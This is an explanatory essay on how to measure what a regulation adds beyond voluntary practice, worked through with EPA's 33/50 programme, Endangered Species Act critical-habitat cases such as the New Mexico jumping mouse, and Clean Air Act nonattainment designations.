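# Counterfactual additionality in regulation: whether mandated rules change outcomes beyond voluntary practice

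## What it means for a rule to change outcomes

A regulation is a legal duty that a government places on firms or people to bring about changes such as less smoke in the air, fewer injuries from a product, or more information for investors. Counterfactual additionality is the part of the change that would not have happened without the duty. It can be much smaller than the total change, because firms often do some or all of what a rule requires before the rule exists. Doing so may save them money, customers or insurers may ask for it, or firms may expect a law and prefer to act early. If most firms already do what a rule requires, nearly all of them can comply with it while it has almost no effect.

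Regulators, judges and economists have worked on this problem for decades. They have had to decide what a habitat designation adds to the protection a species already has, how much of a fall in air pollution was due to clean air law, whether a carbon offset pays to protect a forest that nobody was going to fell, and whether a mandatory product standard would achieve anything a voluntary one does not. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence. Leading developers already test new models for dangerous capabilities before release, so a law requiring such tests adds something only if, without it, they would test differently or use the results differently.

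### The effect as a difference

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the rule. Nobody can observe it once the rule is in force, so a regulator has to describe it. That description is the baseline, and the regulator measures the rule's effects against it. In its guidelines for economic analysis, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2017) defines the baseline as "the best assessment of the world absent the proposed regulation or policy action". That assessment can be wrong, and much of the dispute in the cases that follow is over whether it is.

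Two more terms divide up an outcome. The UK government, in *The Green Book* (2026), its manual for appraising public spending and regulation, uses deadweight for outcomes that would have taken place without any intervention and additionality for outcomes that take place because of it. Its example is a scheme to help an industry grow. Growth that market trends would have delivered anyway is deadweight, and the scheme can claim only what it adds over and above those trends. The effect of a rule is then a subtraction:

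effect = outcome with the rule − outcome without the rule

Suppose a country has 100 plants that give off smoke, and 70 of them already filter it. The legislature requires filters, and a few years later 95 plants have them. If the number would have stayed at 70 without the rule, the effect of the rule is 25 plants. If filters were getting cheaper and 85 plants would have had them by then anyway, the effect is 10. If owners were tiring of the expense and only 50 would have kept their filters running, the effect is 45. An inspector would find 95 plants with filters in all three cases. A before-and-after comparison gives 25 each time because it assumes that the number would have stayed at 70 without the rule.

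An error in the baseline passes into the estimate one for one:

estimated effect = true effect + (counterfactual − baseline)

Suppose 95 plants meet a standard after a rule makes it mandatory, and the regulator assumes that 70 would have met it without the rule. The regulator then credits the rule with 25 plants. If 85 would have met the standard anyway, the real effect is 10 plants, and the regulator's figure is two and a half times too large a count relative to it, an overstatement of 15. If only 50 would have, the real effect is 45 plants, and the regulator understates it by 20.

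Analysts have to remove deadweight from a rule's costs as well as its benefits, because owners who would have bought filters anyway spend nothing extra on them. Every plant, however, bears the cost of proving compliance. If each additional filtered plant brings health benefits worth £2 million more than its filter costs, and records and inspections for all 100 plants cost £30 million, the rule breaks even at 15 additional plants. With 95 plants filtered under the rule, that means 80 would have had filters without it. The UK government calls this break-even point a switching value and asks officials to calculate it for their preferred option. If 70 plants would have had filters anyway, the rule gains £20 million, and if 85 would have, it loses £10 million. Rules that require what most firms already do are often close to breaking even, since the cost of proving compliance grows with the number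 of firms covered, while the benefit grows only with the number whose conduct changes.

### What the effect consists of

The number of filters installed is a crude measure of a rule meant to clean the air. The rule's effect on soot has four parts. Some firms start filtering, some filter better than they would have, and some keep filtering when they would otherwise have stopped. The fourth part is the soot the rule adds, for example when activity moves out of its reach or when firms that did better than the standard required fall back to the minimum.

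To extend the example, suppose each plant produces 10 tonnes of soot a year and the rule requires filters that catch 90% of it. Without the rule, only 50 plants would have gone on filtering, 30 with cheap equipment that catches 80% and 20 with good equipment that catches 95%. Suppose the rule also causes some production to move to places it does not cover, where that production releases 25 tonnes of soot.

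| Part of the effect | Plants | Tonnes of soot a year |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that start | 25 | +225 |
| Firms kept from stopping | 20 | +180 |
| Firms that filter better | 30 | +30 |
| Firms that fall back to the legal minimum | 20 | −10 |
| Production that moves out of reach | – | −25 |
| Net effect | | +400 |

Together, the 95 plants catch 855 tonnes, of which 430 are deadweight. Different invented numbers would change the weights in the table but not its structure. Where nearly every firm already follows the practice and would continue without the rule, the first two rows shrink towards zero and the case for the rule depends on quality.

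The second row is the hardest to document because when a rule keeps a firm from stopping a practice, the data don't change. A plant that had a filter last year still has one this year. Evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as rising costs, rivals that have already given up the practice, or earlier lapses by the same firm.

Losses are easy to miss for a different reason: they often fall outside the group the regulator watches. The UK government distinguishes displacement, where better outcomes in one place come at the expense of places nearby, from leakage, where effects spill out of the target area. Displacement is usually unwelcome, but leakage can be good, as when extra police in one district also reduce crime in the next. *Opening the Brown Box*, a study of how firms changed production under an environmental regulation, used regulatory records and satellite readings to show that emissions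 fell. It also found that firms in the most polluting industries switched from generating their own electricity to buying it. Someone who measured only those firms' chimneys would credit the rule with the whole reduction, although part of the pollution may have moved to whoever now generates their electricity.

### When firms act because they expect a rule

Voluntary practice, meaning what firms do without a legal duty, is an imperfect baseline because the law can influence firms even when it imposes no duty. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, drew four motives for joining voluntary pollution schemes from earlier research: green marketing, pressure from regulators, pressure from interest groups, and traits of the firm such as its size. They add that agencies in Japan and Europe can use the threat of stricter regulation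 to get a voluntary scheme adopted. The prospect of law is then one cause of what firms do under the scheme, even though they have no legal duty to take part.

Suppose that 20 of the 70 plants that filter before any duty exists do so only because they expect a mandate. "Without the rule" can then mean two things. If the government abandons the idea permanently and everyone believes it, those 20 switch off their filters, 50 plants still filter, and the effect of legislating is 45 plants. If the bill merely fails this year and remains likely to return, all 70 keep filtering and the effect is 25. The larger number is the combined effect of the rule and the expectation of it, and the smaller one is what the rule adds when plants already expect it. Both answers are legitimate, and an analyst has to choose between them before calculating.

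The choice of start date can add to the error. Suppose a bill prompts 15 more plants to install filters before it takes effect. An evaluator who measures from the effective date sees the number of plants with filters rise from 85 to 95 and credits the law with 10, although the bill and the law together prompted 25 plants to install them. Measuring from the date the bill was introduced captures the other 15, but it also counts any plant that would have installed a filter in those months anyway.

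Anticipation therefore weakens a common objection to regulation, that a mandate is pointless because firms already do what it would require. If they do it because they expect a mandate, dropping the mandate removes their reason. But an advocate could credit any good conduct to some expected rule, so the claim needs to be checked. Anticipation probably had little effect on practices that began long before anyone proposed a law, or that are equally common among firms in places where no law is expected. If firms relax their practices after a bill fails, that suggests they were acting in anticipation of it.

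### How official guidance treats the baseline

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews major US regulations, instructs agencies on this kind of analysis in Circular A-4. The original 2003 version is in force. OMB issued a revision in November 2023. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revision applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to other final rules from 1 January 2025, until OMB rescinded it in February 2025. OMB did so because Executive Order 14192 directed it to revoke the revision and reinstate the version of 17 September 2003 (White House, 2025).

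The 2003 text and the draft revision treat trends similarly. Hay and Xie (2023) found that in both, OMB encourages agencies to use a "no-action" baseline and to forecast the world without the regulation. Agencies should consider how the market is evolving, changes in outside factors that affect costs and benefits, changes in other regulations, and how far firms comply with existing rules. Any trend towards or away from filtering therefore belongs in the baseline. Hay and Xie do not list voluntary action separately, so an agency would have to include it under the evolution of the market.

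The draft departed from the older text on one point relevant to anticipation. In certain circumstances, it recommended a post-statutory baseline, which takes an act of Congress as given and counts only what the agency's own rule adds to it. For example, 70 plants might have filters without the act, and 15 more might fit them as soon as it passes, before the agency writes its rule. If the rule then brings the total to 95, it adds 10 plants measured against the post-statutory baseline of 85, or 25 measured against the pre-statutory baseline of 70.

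The UK government calls its no-action case "business as usual" and is more explicit about what firms do unprompted. Officials should consider how individuals and organisations will pursue their own objectives without new intervention, rather than treat business as usual as doing nothing. The case for change should explain why businesses, households and charities cannot achieve the outcome themselves. Business as usual stays in the final comparison even when it fails to meet the policy's objectives, so that decision makers can always see it. Officials should also avoid setting it to zero and showing only the increments. In the smoke example, a minister would see 85 plants against 95, not just "+10". The manual warns that overestimating the costs and risks of business as usual makes government action look unduly attractive, and that underestimating them has the opposite effect. These instructions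 also apply to law-making, because departments have to follow the same manual when they prepare regulatory impact assessments.

Agencies with good instructions can still produce poor baselines. EPA acknowledges that analysts must balance a rigorous baseline against judicial and statutory deadlines. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, graded the regulatory analyses of US agencies from 2008 to 2010 and gave their baselines an average of 2.4 out of 5. Of 72 rules, four had no clear baseline, and 15 more had one that the agency asserted without analysis or evidence. These grades are old and come from one organisation, but the 2003 Circular applied in that period, as it does again today. Some schemes use a proxy instead of forecasting what would happen without them. The common practice test in carbon markets, for example, checks whether an activity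 is already too widespread to be credited to the scheme.

### The 33/50 programme

EPA's first voluntary pollution programme shows how ignoring a trend can distort an estimate. In 1991 the agency wrote to the chief executives of companies that released any of 17 high-priority toxic chemicals and asked them to help cut national releases from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Vidovic and Khanna report that about 1,300 companies, which had accounted for more than 60% of the 1988 emissions, agreed to take part. EPA set no targets for individual firms and no penalties for staying out or dropping out. It offered publicity, certificates and a chance to share information on technology. Releases and transfers of the 17 chemicals fell by 47% during the programme, and EPA announced that it had reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early.

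Measuring the goals from 1988 made the programme's results look better than they were, because the first letters did not go out until March 1991 and any cuts firms made in between counted towards the goals. Vidovic and Khanna report that firms that later joined had cut their releases more between 1988 and 1990 than firms that did not.

Comparing the change since 1991 among those who joined with the change among those who stayed out removes part of the problem. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Vidovic and Khanna give the raw percentages for several sets of firms and facilities.

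| Fall in releases of the 17 chemicals, 1991–1995 | Joined | Did not join |
|---|---|---|
| Stock-market-listed firms (197 and 171) | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| All firms in EPA's data (1,287 and 6,143) | 41.8% | 30.4% |
| Facilities of the 197 listed firms that joined (126 and 1,908) | 46.3% | 42.8% |
| Facilities of all firms that joined (1,060 and 5,751) | 52.3% | 39.5% |

The gap runs from slightly below zero to almost 13 percentage points, depending on which facilities are counted. Even in the last row, which is the most favourable to the programme, the facilities that did not join achieved about three quarters of the reduction of those that did. On the raw figures, most of the reduction EPA announced would have happened anyway, and it is unclear whether the programme caused the rest. It may not have, because the firms that volunteered were bigger polluters and may have had more cheap reductions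 available.

Khanna and Damon (1999) addressed that problem in a study of the US chemical industry. After correcting for firms' choice to take part and for other differences between them, they concluded that participation led to a statistically significant decline in toxic releases over 1991–93. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna, who also wrote the 2011 study, came to the opposite conclusion in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?* (2007). They used a broader sample, manufacturing firms from 19 industry groups that EPA had invited in 1991, and followed it to 1995. They found that the programme may have attracted some of the worst polluters, but that the fall in emissions came from an independent trend. An EPA working paper on voluntary programmes (2016) calls the evidence on national schemes mixed, and notes that even in the favourable 1999 study the participants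 fell short of the programme's overall goals.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011) tried to settle the question by studying individual facilities. EPA recognised a whole company as a participant even if only one of its plants had signed up, so a single plant gained no recognition of its own by joining. They studied 2,034 facilities whose parent companies had all joined, 126 of which had also made a commitment themselves. They estimated how likely each parent was to join, then how likely each facility was, and used the predicted likelihood instead of the actual choice to explain emissions. They also included each facility's earlier emissions, so that they would not attribute a decline already under way to joining. They found no association between participation and the fall in releases.

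The comparison plants in this design belonged to companies that had also promised reductions, and a company could keep its promise by cutting at any of its plants. Some of the "untreated" plants may therefore have been responding to the programme, which would pull the estimate towards zero. Bi and Khanna (2009) compared participating facilities with all others, whatever the parent company had done, and did find a statistically significant decline. Vidovic and Khanna also concede that their listed firms may be unrepresentative, so they ran a second analysis on a much larger sample. The evidence supports a small effect or none, and it rules out attributing the 47% to the programme. A 2007 review of several voluntary programmes, published in the magazine *Resources*, similarly found no truly convincing evidence of dramatic improvement.

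Regulation is one possible explanation for the trend itself. Many of the 17 chemicals were also hazardous air pollutants, which federal rules were due to cover later in the decade, and Vidovic and Khanna point out that a facility preparing for those rules would have cut its 33/50 releases with or without the programme. Innes and Sam (2008) report that earlier researchers had found potential liability to be one of the reasons firms joined, though in the 2011 study measures of regulatory pressure were generally poor predictors of which facilities did. According to EPA's working paper, a regulatory threat affects every emitter, so differences between participants and non-participants fade over time. Comparing the two groups can therefore show that signing a pledge made little difference, but it cannot detect a cause that affected both groups together. The decline that would have happened without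 the 33/50 programme may have been partly an early effect of the Clean Air Act.

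## Critical habitat: measuring what a designation adds to a listing

Economists could not fully separate the effect of EPA's 33/50 programme from the early effect of the Clean Air Act. A similar problem arises within a single statute, the US Endangered Species Act of 1973. Under the Act, officials list a species as endangered or threatened and designate its critical habitat, the places essential to its conservation. Since Congress amended the Act in 1978, they have had to consider the economic impact of a designation, but they may not consider the cost of a listing. They therefore have to decide which costs come from the designation and which from the listing, and ranchers, environmental groups and the government have argued over the method in court for a quarter of a century.

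### What a listing does and what a designation adds

The Fish and Wildlife Service (the Service) administers the Endangered Species Act for most land species, and the National Marine Fisheries Service for most marine ones. Protection builds up in a set order, which the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Mexico and neighbouring states, described in *Northern New Mexico Stockman's Association v. United States Fish and Wildlife Service* (2022).

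The Service decides whether to list a species using only scientific and commercial data, without considering the cost of protecting it. Once a species is listed as endangered, nobody may "take" it, which includes harming, harassing, trapping or killing it. Federal agencies must also consult the Service to make sure that nothing they authorise, fund or carry out is likely to jeopardise the species' continued existence.

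The Service must then designate critical habitat. Places where the species lives qualify if they have features essential to its conservation that may need special management. Other places qualify only if the Service determines that the places themselves are essential. Designation adds a separate ban on federal agencies authorising, funding or carrying out anything likely to destroy or "adversely modify" the habitat.

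The jeopardy and adverse modification bans apply to federal agencies and affect private people only through those agencies. They affect a rancher who grazes cattle in a national forest, because he needs a permit from the US Forest Service and that agency has to consult, but not one who grazes cattle on his own land without a federal permit or federal money.

The duty to weigh costs comes from section 4(b)(2). Before designating an area, officials must consider the economic impact, the impact on national security and any other relevant impact of including it. They may exclude an area if the benefits of doing so outweigh the benefits of including it, unless the exclusion would lead to the species' extinction. The dispute is over what counts as the impact of a designation. Under the incremental approach, which courts often call the baseline approach, it is a difference:

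impact of a designation = costs with listing and designation − costs with listing alone

The coextensive approach counts every cost that the designation would cause on its own, including costs that the listing already causes. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, illustrated the contrast in *Arizona Cattle Growers' Association v. Ken Salazar* (2010). Suppose that listing an owl leads to a ban on logging in a forest, and that designating the forest would independently lead to the same ban. The coextensive approach counts the ban among the designation's costs, but the incremental approach does not.

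### Why the increment came out near zero

In 1986 the two agencies issued joint regulations that defined jeopardy and adverse modification in much the same way. Both definitions referred to the species' survival and recovery, as the agencies later explained in the Federal Register (2013), the US government's official journal. In practice, an action that failed the adverse modification test would also fail the jeopardy test, so the ban on adverse modification blocked no additional actions.

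An invented example shows how this affected the calculation. Federal agencies plan a number of projects in a river valley, and the jeopardy ban forces them to alter eight, at $1 million each. In the first row of the table, both bans have the same test. In the second, the habitat ban has a wider test, so designation forces changes to two more projects.

| Test for adverse modification | Projects altered with listing alone | Projects altered with listing and designation | Incremental cost of designation | Coextensive cost of designation |
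|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for jeopardy | 8 | 8 | $0 | $8 million |
| Wider than for jeopardy | 8 | 10 | $2 million | $10 million |

In 1997 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service published an economic analysis of critical habitat for the southwestern willow flycatcher, an endangered bird. The Service counted only the impacts that the designation would add to those of the listing. It reasoned that every action that adversely modified the habitat would also jeopardise the bird, so it expected the designation to add no restrictions on federal agencies. The Tenth Circuit rejected the analysis in *New Mexico Cattle Growers* (2001). The court reasoned that Congress had required some consideration of economic impact at the designation stage, and that a method that nearly always found no impact made this requirement "virtually meaningless". It told the Service to analyse all the impacts of a designation,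 including those that other causes, such as the listing, would also produce.

The judges saw that the zero came from the definitions, which they noted had caused confusion. Nobody in the case had challenged the definitions' validity, so the judges changed the accounting instead. This gave the ranchers a cost figure, but one of limited use for the Service's decision. In the first row of the table, an official who left the valley out of the designation to save $8 million would save nothing, because the jeopardy ban would still force changes to the same eight projects.

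Between 2002 and 2007 the two agencies generally followed the Tenth Circuit and analysed the broader set of costs.

### Separating the two bans

The Fifth Circuit rejected the definition itself in *Sierra Club* (2001), as did the Ninth Circuit in *Gifford Pinchot Task Force* (2004). According to the agencies' account in the Federal Register, the Ninth Circuit held that the definition gave critical habitat too little protection, because Congress had meant such habitat to support a species' recovery. The agencies then began applying the adverse modification ban so that it could have an effect of its own, and later wrote a new definition. Under the new definition, an action adversely modifies habitat if it "appreciably diminishes the value of critical habitat as a whole" for the conservation of the species. An action jeopardises a species if it makes survival and recovery appreciably less likely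 by reducing the species' reproduction, numbers or distribution.

The difference is easiest to see where the animal is absent. Suppose a federal agency wants to clear the banks of a stream where no endangered mice live, but where the nearest population would have to spread in order to recover. Clearing the banks would not change the mice's present numbers or range, so the jeopardy ban may not stop it. It would make the habitat less valuable for conservation, so the adverse modification ban could. In this case, designation can add protection beyond the listing, as in the second row of the table.

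In the Arizona case, the Ninth Circuit addressed how to count the costs of a designation. The Service had listed the Mexican spotted owl as threatened in 1993 and designated 4.6 million acres only after a lawsuit in 1995 to compel it. It revoked that designation in 1998 after a challenge, designated 4.6 million acres again in 2001, lost that rule as well, and designated about 8.6 million acres in 2004. A ranchers' association challenged the 2004 designation, relying on the Tenth Circuit's decision. The Ninth Circuit replied that the earlier decision rested on "a faulty premise", because it relied on an invalid definition, and that the incremental approach was more logical. Costs that will exist whatever the agency decides should not count in a comparison meant to inform that decision. The judges also found it strange to suppose that Congress had barred the Service from considering the cost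 of a listing and then required it to consider the same cost at the next step.

The association also argued that there is no earlier state to use as a baseline when the Service lists a species and designates its habitat at the same time, as the Act allows. The judges answered that a listing is still a legal precondition for a designation, so an analyst can subtract the listing's burdens even if both take effect on the same day. The baseline is a world with the listing but without the designation, whether or not that world ever existed.

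In a footnote, the judges asked whether an analyst who ignores the listing when counting a designation's costs should also assume, when counting its benefits, that the species would otherwise have no protection. In the valley example, if each altered project in the second row of the table brings conservation benefits worth $1.5 million, the two additional projects bring $3 million in benefits for $2 million in costs, so designation gains $1 million. Counting both benefits and costs coextensively gives $15 million against $10 million, which overstates the gain fivefold. Comparing coextensive costs with incremental benefits gives a loss of $7 million.

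Coextensive counting doesn't reliably help landowners either, though they have usually been the ones asking for it. If the two additional projects brought benefits of only $0.5 million each, the costs of designation would exceed its benefits by $1 million. Counting both costs and benefits coextensively would still show $13 million in benefits against $10 million in costs, because the gains from the eight projects that the listing already covers would outweigh the loss on the other two.

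### The world with and the world without

The agencies wrote the incremental approach into their regulations in 2013, in a rule prompted by a narrower instruction. In February 2012 President Obama had told the Secretary of the Interior to publish a draft economic analysis with each proposed designation, so that the public could comment on the science and the economics at the same time.

Under the rule, officials compare the impacts with and without the designation. The scenario without it includes the listing and every other protection the species and its habitat would have anyway. Analysts identify in general terms what protection the designation would add, then estimate how that would affect federal actions. An impact counts if it would not occur "but for" the designation. Analysts should leave out improbable or speculative impacts, but they need not give a numerical likelihood for the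 rest, and they may describe impacts in words instead of figures.

The comparison requires some judgement under the rule. Analysts may count the effects of state or local laws that the designation triggers, since these would not arise without it. They may also study the full cost of conserving a species as background. They should avoid predicting how particular consultations will end. This keeps the agencies from prejudging cases, but it means that the incremental figure depends on a general judgement about what the Service would have demanded under the jeopardy ban alone. Overstating those demands makes the estimated cost of the designation too low.

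The agencies acknowledged that, apart from the earlier publication date, the 2013 rule would merely codify what they already did, so by its own incremental test the rule added little. This mattered in court in 2022, when the Service asked the Tenth Circuit to defer to the rule under *Chevron*, a doctrine then in force under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The judges declined. The Service had routinely used the incremental approach outside their circuit before 2013, so in their view the rule only clarified existing practice and did not qualify for deference. They still accepted the method on its merits.

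### A designation worked through: the jumping mouse

The 2022 case concerned the New Mexico meadow jumping mouse, which lives in thick vegetation beside flowing water and hibernates for most of the year. In the short summer it has to find enough food and nesting material nearby, so it is vulnerable to anything that strips vegetation from stream banks. Researchers had documented 29 populations since 2005, and the Service suspected that 11 of them had already died out. It listed the mouse as endangered in 2014. In 2016 it designated nearly 14,000 acres of streamside land in New Mexico, Colorado and Arizona, including areas without mice, because the occupied areas were too small and scattered to support resilient populations.

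A contractor, Industrial Economics, prepared the economic analysis. It first set aside every burden that landowners and other users of the land would bear without the designation, including the burdens of the listing. It then looked for costs due to the designation alone. A minor part of these costs was administrative, since federal agencies would have to consult the Service about effects on the habitat.

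Most of the cost came from cattle, which gather along streams, trample the banks, collapse burrows and eat the cover the mouse needs. The Service expected that it or others would pay for fences and for new water sources away from the streams. Ranchers might have to change how they rotated their herds, and the Forest Service might allow less grazing on some allotments, the areas of national forest assigned to permit holders. In one of the two units at issue in the lawsuit, critical habitat covered less than 5% of any allotment, and the contractor expected ranchers there to move their cattle elsewhere on the allotment at minimal cost.

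The analysis put the total cost at $23 million, which the Service judged to be well below its benchmark of $100 million from the executive order on major regulations. The benchmark refers to an annual effect on the economy, while the judges' opinion gives the $23 million as a total without stating a period. The opinion also puts grazing and consultation costs in a single subunit at $3.4 million a year, which is consistent with the total only if the total covers fewer than seven years. The designation falls below the benchmark whether the $23 million is annual or spread over several years, but the figures are a weak guide to the cost for any one place.

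The Service listed the benefits without putting a money value on them: better conservation of the mouse, less grazing in its habitat, improved soil and water, gains for other species, and the educational value of mapping important habitat. It excluded 230 acres belonging to two tribes, Isleta Pueblo and Ohkay Owingeh, because conservation partnerships already protected the habitat there. It kept a subunit that a commenter wanted excluded, partly because no conservation plan was in place. Both decisions were judgements about additionality, since the Service was asking what protection the land would have without the designation. It made no exclusions on economic grounds, and the judges found that it had given the greatest weight to conservation and had generally disregarded the economic benefits of excluding areas.

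### What the ranchers objected to

Two ranchers' associations sued, one from northern New Mexico and the other from Otero County in the south of the state. They mainly argued that the Tenth Circuit's 2001 decision still bound the Service to count coextensive costs. The judges rejected this argument because they read the earlier ruling as a response to definitions that had since changed. They cited the $23 million as proof that the incremental approach no longer made the economic analysis meaningless, and saw no reason to include the costs of a listing "only to subtract them later in the process".

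The ranchers' stronger objection was that, in places where the species already lives, the Service could still attribute every cost to the animal's presence and none to the designation. The Service replied that the two sets of protections do overlap there. Damaging the habitat of an animal as dependent on its surroundings as the jumping mouse threatens its survival, so the jeopardy ban would require much the same precautions. The judges conceded that a designation of only occupied land might show few incremental costs. They upheld this one because it also included unoccupied land, and left any wrongly attributed costs to future lawsuits.

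A total above zero shows that the method can find a cost, but not that the contractor correctly separated the costs of the designation from those of the listing. A fence beside an occupied stream protects both the mouse and its habitat, and nobody can observe whether the Service would have asked for the fence without the designation. The ranchers were right that the party with an interest in a low figure makes that judgement. But counting the whole fence as a cost of the designation would replace an uncertain estimate with one that is wrong whenever the listing would have required the fence anyway.

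The ranchers also claimed losses that were not in the contractor's total. Many of them own private land with a federal grazing permit attached, and several stated that buyers now valued such land less. One association submitted a detailed appraisal of the lost value. The contractor had written that public attitudes to the Act can affect owners "regardless of whether such limits are actually imposed", and had described three earlier designations that imposed costs on neighbouring private property or lowered its value. It did not estimate this effect for the ranchers' land, which lay outside the boundary. The judges accepted the fear of lost value as a reason to let the ranchers sue, but did not require the Service to estimate the loss.

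If a designation's reputation lowers the price of a private ranch, the loss is incremental in the ordinary sense, because it would not happen without the designation. The analysis omits this loss because, under the 2013 rule, analysts look at activities that require federal consultation, and the sale of a private ranch does not. An analysis can therefore follow the incremental approach faithfully and still miss part of the increment. The Service's position on water was stronger. The ranchers said they would lose water rights in the forests because of the designation, but during the rulemaking they gave no evidence of what rights they held or what those were worth, and the Service had already included the cost of new water sources for cattle.

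### The same low figure, two uses

While the two bans meant the same thing, the Service held that critical habitat was "unhelpful, duplicative, and unnecessary". An agency short of staff and money has good reason to avoid designations that add nothing to a listing, and the Service did decline designations on the ground that they added little. The owl's first designation came only after a lawsuit.

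If designating critical habitat adds little protection beyond a listing, it also adds little cost, and if it adds no cost, no landowner can show an economic reason to exclude his land. The same low estimate can therefore support both declining to designate any habitat for a species and refusing to exclude any part of a designation. Either use can be valid as long as the estimate is applied to both benefits and costs. An official who calls a designation redundant when asked to make one cannot then claim large conservation benefits for it when a rancher asks for an exclusion, unless the effect of designation has changed in between. It did change after *Gifford Pinchot*, when the ban on adverse modification covered more, so both the benefits and the costs could rise.

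A critical habitat designation should add the most to a listing on unoccupied land, because the listing protects animals and does little for a place that has none. The designation may therefore add little cost or protection if it covers only occupied land, but it can add a good deal of both if it extends to unoccupied land.

Checking these forecasts against outcomes is harder than making them. Comparing population trends in species with and without critical habitat would not isolate the effect of designation, because the two groups differ in other ways, as did the firms that joined 33/50 and those that did not. Lawsuits force some designations, and groups that sue for a species may also raise money for it and press agencies on its behalf. Species with designated habitat may also have been listed longer, which gives the other protections more time to work.

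A difference-in-differences study could compare changes in land prices on either side of a critical habitat boundary. If buyers avoid land near a designated area as well as inside it, as the New Mexico ranchers argued, the estimate would be too small. Anticipation could also distort the estimate, because the Service proposed the jumping mouse's listing and critical habitat on the same day in 2013 but didn't make the designation final until 2016.

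### The revisions proposed in November 2025

In November 2025 the Trump administration proposed four changes to the rules under the Act. The Service proposed two alone, and both agencies proposed the other two together, according to *Trump Administration Proposes a Series of Endangered Species Act Revisions* (2025), a notice from the SBA Office of Advocacy, the federal office that represents small businesses. The Service published final versions of its own two on 21 July 2026, and they took effect on 20 August, according to the National Law Review's *FWS Resurrects ESA Rules on Threatened Species Protections and Critical Habitat Exclusions* (2026).

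Under the new exclusion rule, the increment has more influence on which areas are designated. The 2013 rule let the Service keep an area in a designation even if the benefits of excluding it were greater than the benefits of including it. The Service must now exclude such an area unless doing so would lead to extinction. It must also analyze whether to exclude a particular area whenever someone submits credible information showing a meaningful impact there. Relevant effects include jobs, property values, permits and public safety, and the Service must give weight to information from people with expertise or first-hand knowledge unless other evidence rebuts it. The New Mexico ranchers could more easily raise the loss of land value they described under this rule. In the jumping mouse case, the Service could generally disregard the economic benefits of exclusion, but it could now do so only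 by finding that they did not outweigh the benefits of designation.

Environmental groups including WildEarth Guardians have sued, arguing that the rule gives industry "an effective veto" over habitat decisions (complaint published by the environmental law organisation Earthjustice, 2026). That is stronger than the rule's terms, since a company's evidence obliges the Service to carry out an analysis but not to reach a particular result. Still, a mandatory comparison may favour industry, because a company can usually put a figure on its costs, while the Service often describes conservation benefits only in words. The rule covers only designations completed after 20 August 2026, so it does not apply to the roughly 1.53 million acres in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Designation of Critical Habitat for the Rusty Patched Bumble Bee* (2026), published on 1 June.

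Under the other final rule, the Service will no longer automatically give newly listed threatened species most of the protections that endangered species receive. It will instead write protections for each species.

The two joint proposals cover consultation and the procedures for listing species and designating habitat. The NOAA Fisheries page *2025 Proposed Rules to Revise Endangered Species Act Regulations* (2025) still listed them as proposed in late May 2026. *Proposed ESA Changes Would Restore Key Trump 1.0 Regulations*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, describes two provisions that bear on additionality. One would allow the agencies to find a designation "not prudent" when the only threats to a habitat come from causes that no measure arising from a federal consultation could address. This is a counterfactual test of whether the designation's main legal tool could change the outcome.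 The other would allow them to designate unoccupied land only where occupied land is inadequate for the species' conservation. If the agencies adopt this second provision, designations will tend to shrink towards places where listing already provides most of the protection, and the measured costs and protection that designations add should fall.

The baseline has also changed, because the two agencies have withdrawn their definitions of "harm". Under those definitions, a person could unlawfully take an animal by degrading its habitat so badly that it died or suffered injury. The withdrawal took effect on 14 September 2026, according to *Recent Endangered Species Act Rule Deletes Regulatory Definitions Of "Harm"* (2026), an article on Mondaq. An internal memo from the Service now limits "take" to acts "intentionally and purposefully directed at a particular animal". The consultation duties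 remain, including the ban on adverse modification. For projects that involve a federal agency, a listing may therefore prevent less habitat damage than it used to, and an unchanged designation would add more protection. For private projects with no federal link, a designation still adds nothing directly, so it does not replace the protection lost from the listing. Twenty-one state attorneys general have joined one of several lawsuits against the withdrawal, and the baseline will move back if a court restores the old definitions.

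## Clean air rules: measured effects and a forecast overtaken by the market

Researchers have difficulty finding land outside a critical habitat boundary that is comparable to the land inside it. The US Clean Air Act also works through designations, but EPA bases them largely on whether measured pollution exceeds a fixed limit, and it keeps measuring the air in places above and below that limit. Economists can therefore estimate what a designation changed, although their estimates for one rule differ by a factor of three.

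### How a county becomes a nonattainment area

Under the Act, EPA sets national ceilings on the concentration of common pollutants in outdoor air and designates areas that exceed them as "nonattainment" areas. Most of the recent research concerns PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometres across, which damage health. EPA adopted its first PM2.5 standards in 1997, but lawsuits delayed them, and the designations took effect only in April 2005.

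According to Sager and Singer's *Clean identification?* (2023), EPA chose the areas by averaging 2001–03 readings from ground monitors and comparing the result with an annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air (µg/m³). Only about a fifth of counties had a monitor. Because pollution drifts, one monitor over the limit usually led EPA to designate a whole metropolitan area, including counties with clean air or no monitor. EPA designated 208 counties in total.

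The state must first write a plan for bringing the area under the limit. Such plans typically include permits, emission-capture equipment, retrofits and inspections. If a state fails to act or writes an inadequate plan, EPA can withhold federal highway money, ban permits for major new sources of the pollutant, or impose its own plan. Counties that meet the standard must still follow the rest of the Act, including national limits on car exhaust. Comparing the two groups therefore measures only what the designation adds to those other rules, not the effect of the Act as a whole.

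The threshold is useful because a county measuring 15.1 is probably much like one measuring 14.9. If the first county's air improves faster after 2005, the designation is the likely reason. Evaluators can make a similar comparison for any law that applies only above a certain number, including AI laws that cover only developers above a certain size. But few counties are that close to the limit, so most researchers have compared all the designated counties with all the others.

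### Difference-in-differences, step by step

Suppose that before a rule, the air in the designated counties averages 20 µg/m³ and the air elsewhere averages 10. The table gives invented readings for five years later.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designated counties | 20 | 15 | −5 |
| Other counties | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −4 |

Subtracting each group's earlier reading from its later one removes the effect of anything permanent about a place, such as a valley that traps smoke. Subtracting one group's change from the other's then removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a recession or cleaner cars. The remaining fall of 4 µg/m³ is the estimated effect of the designation.

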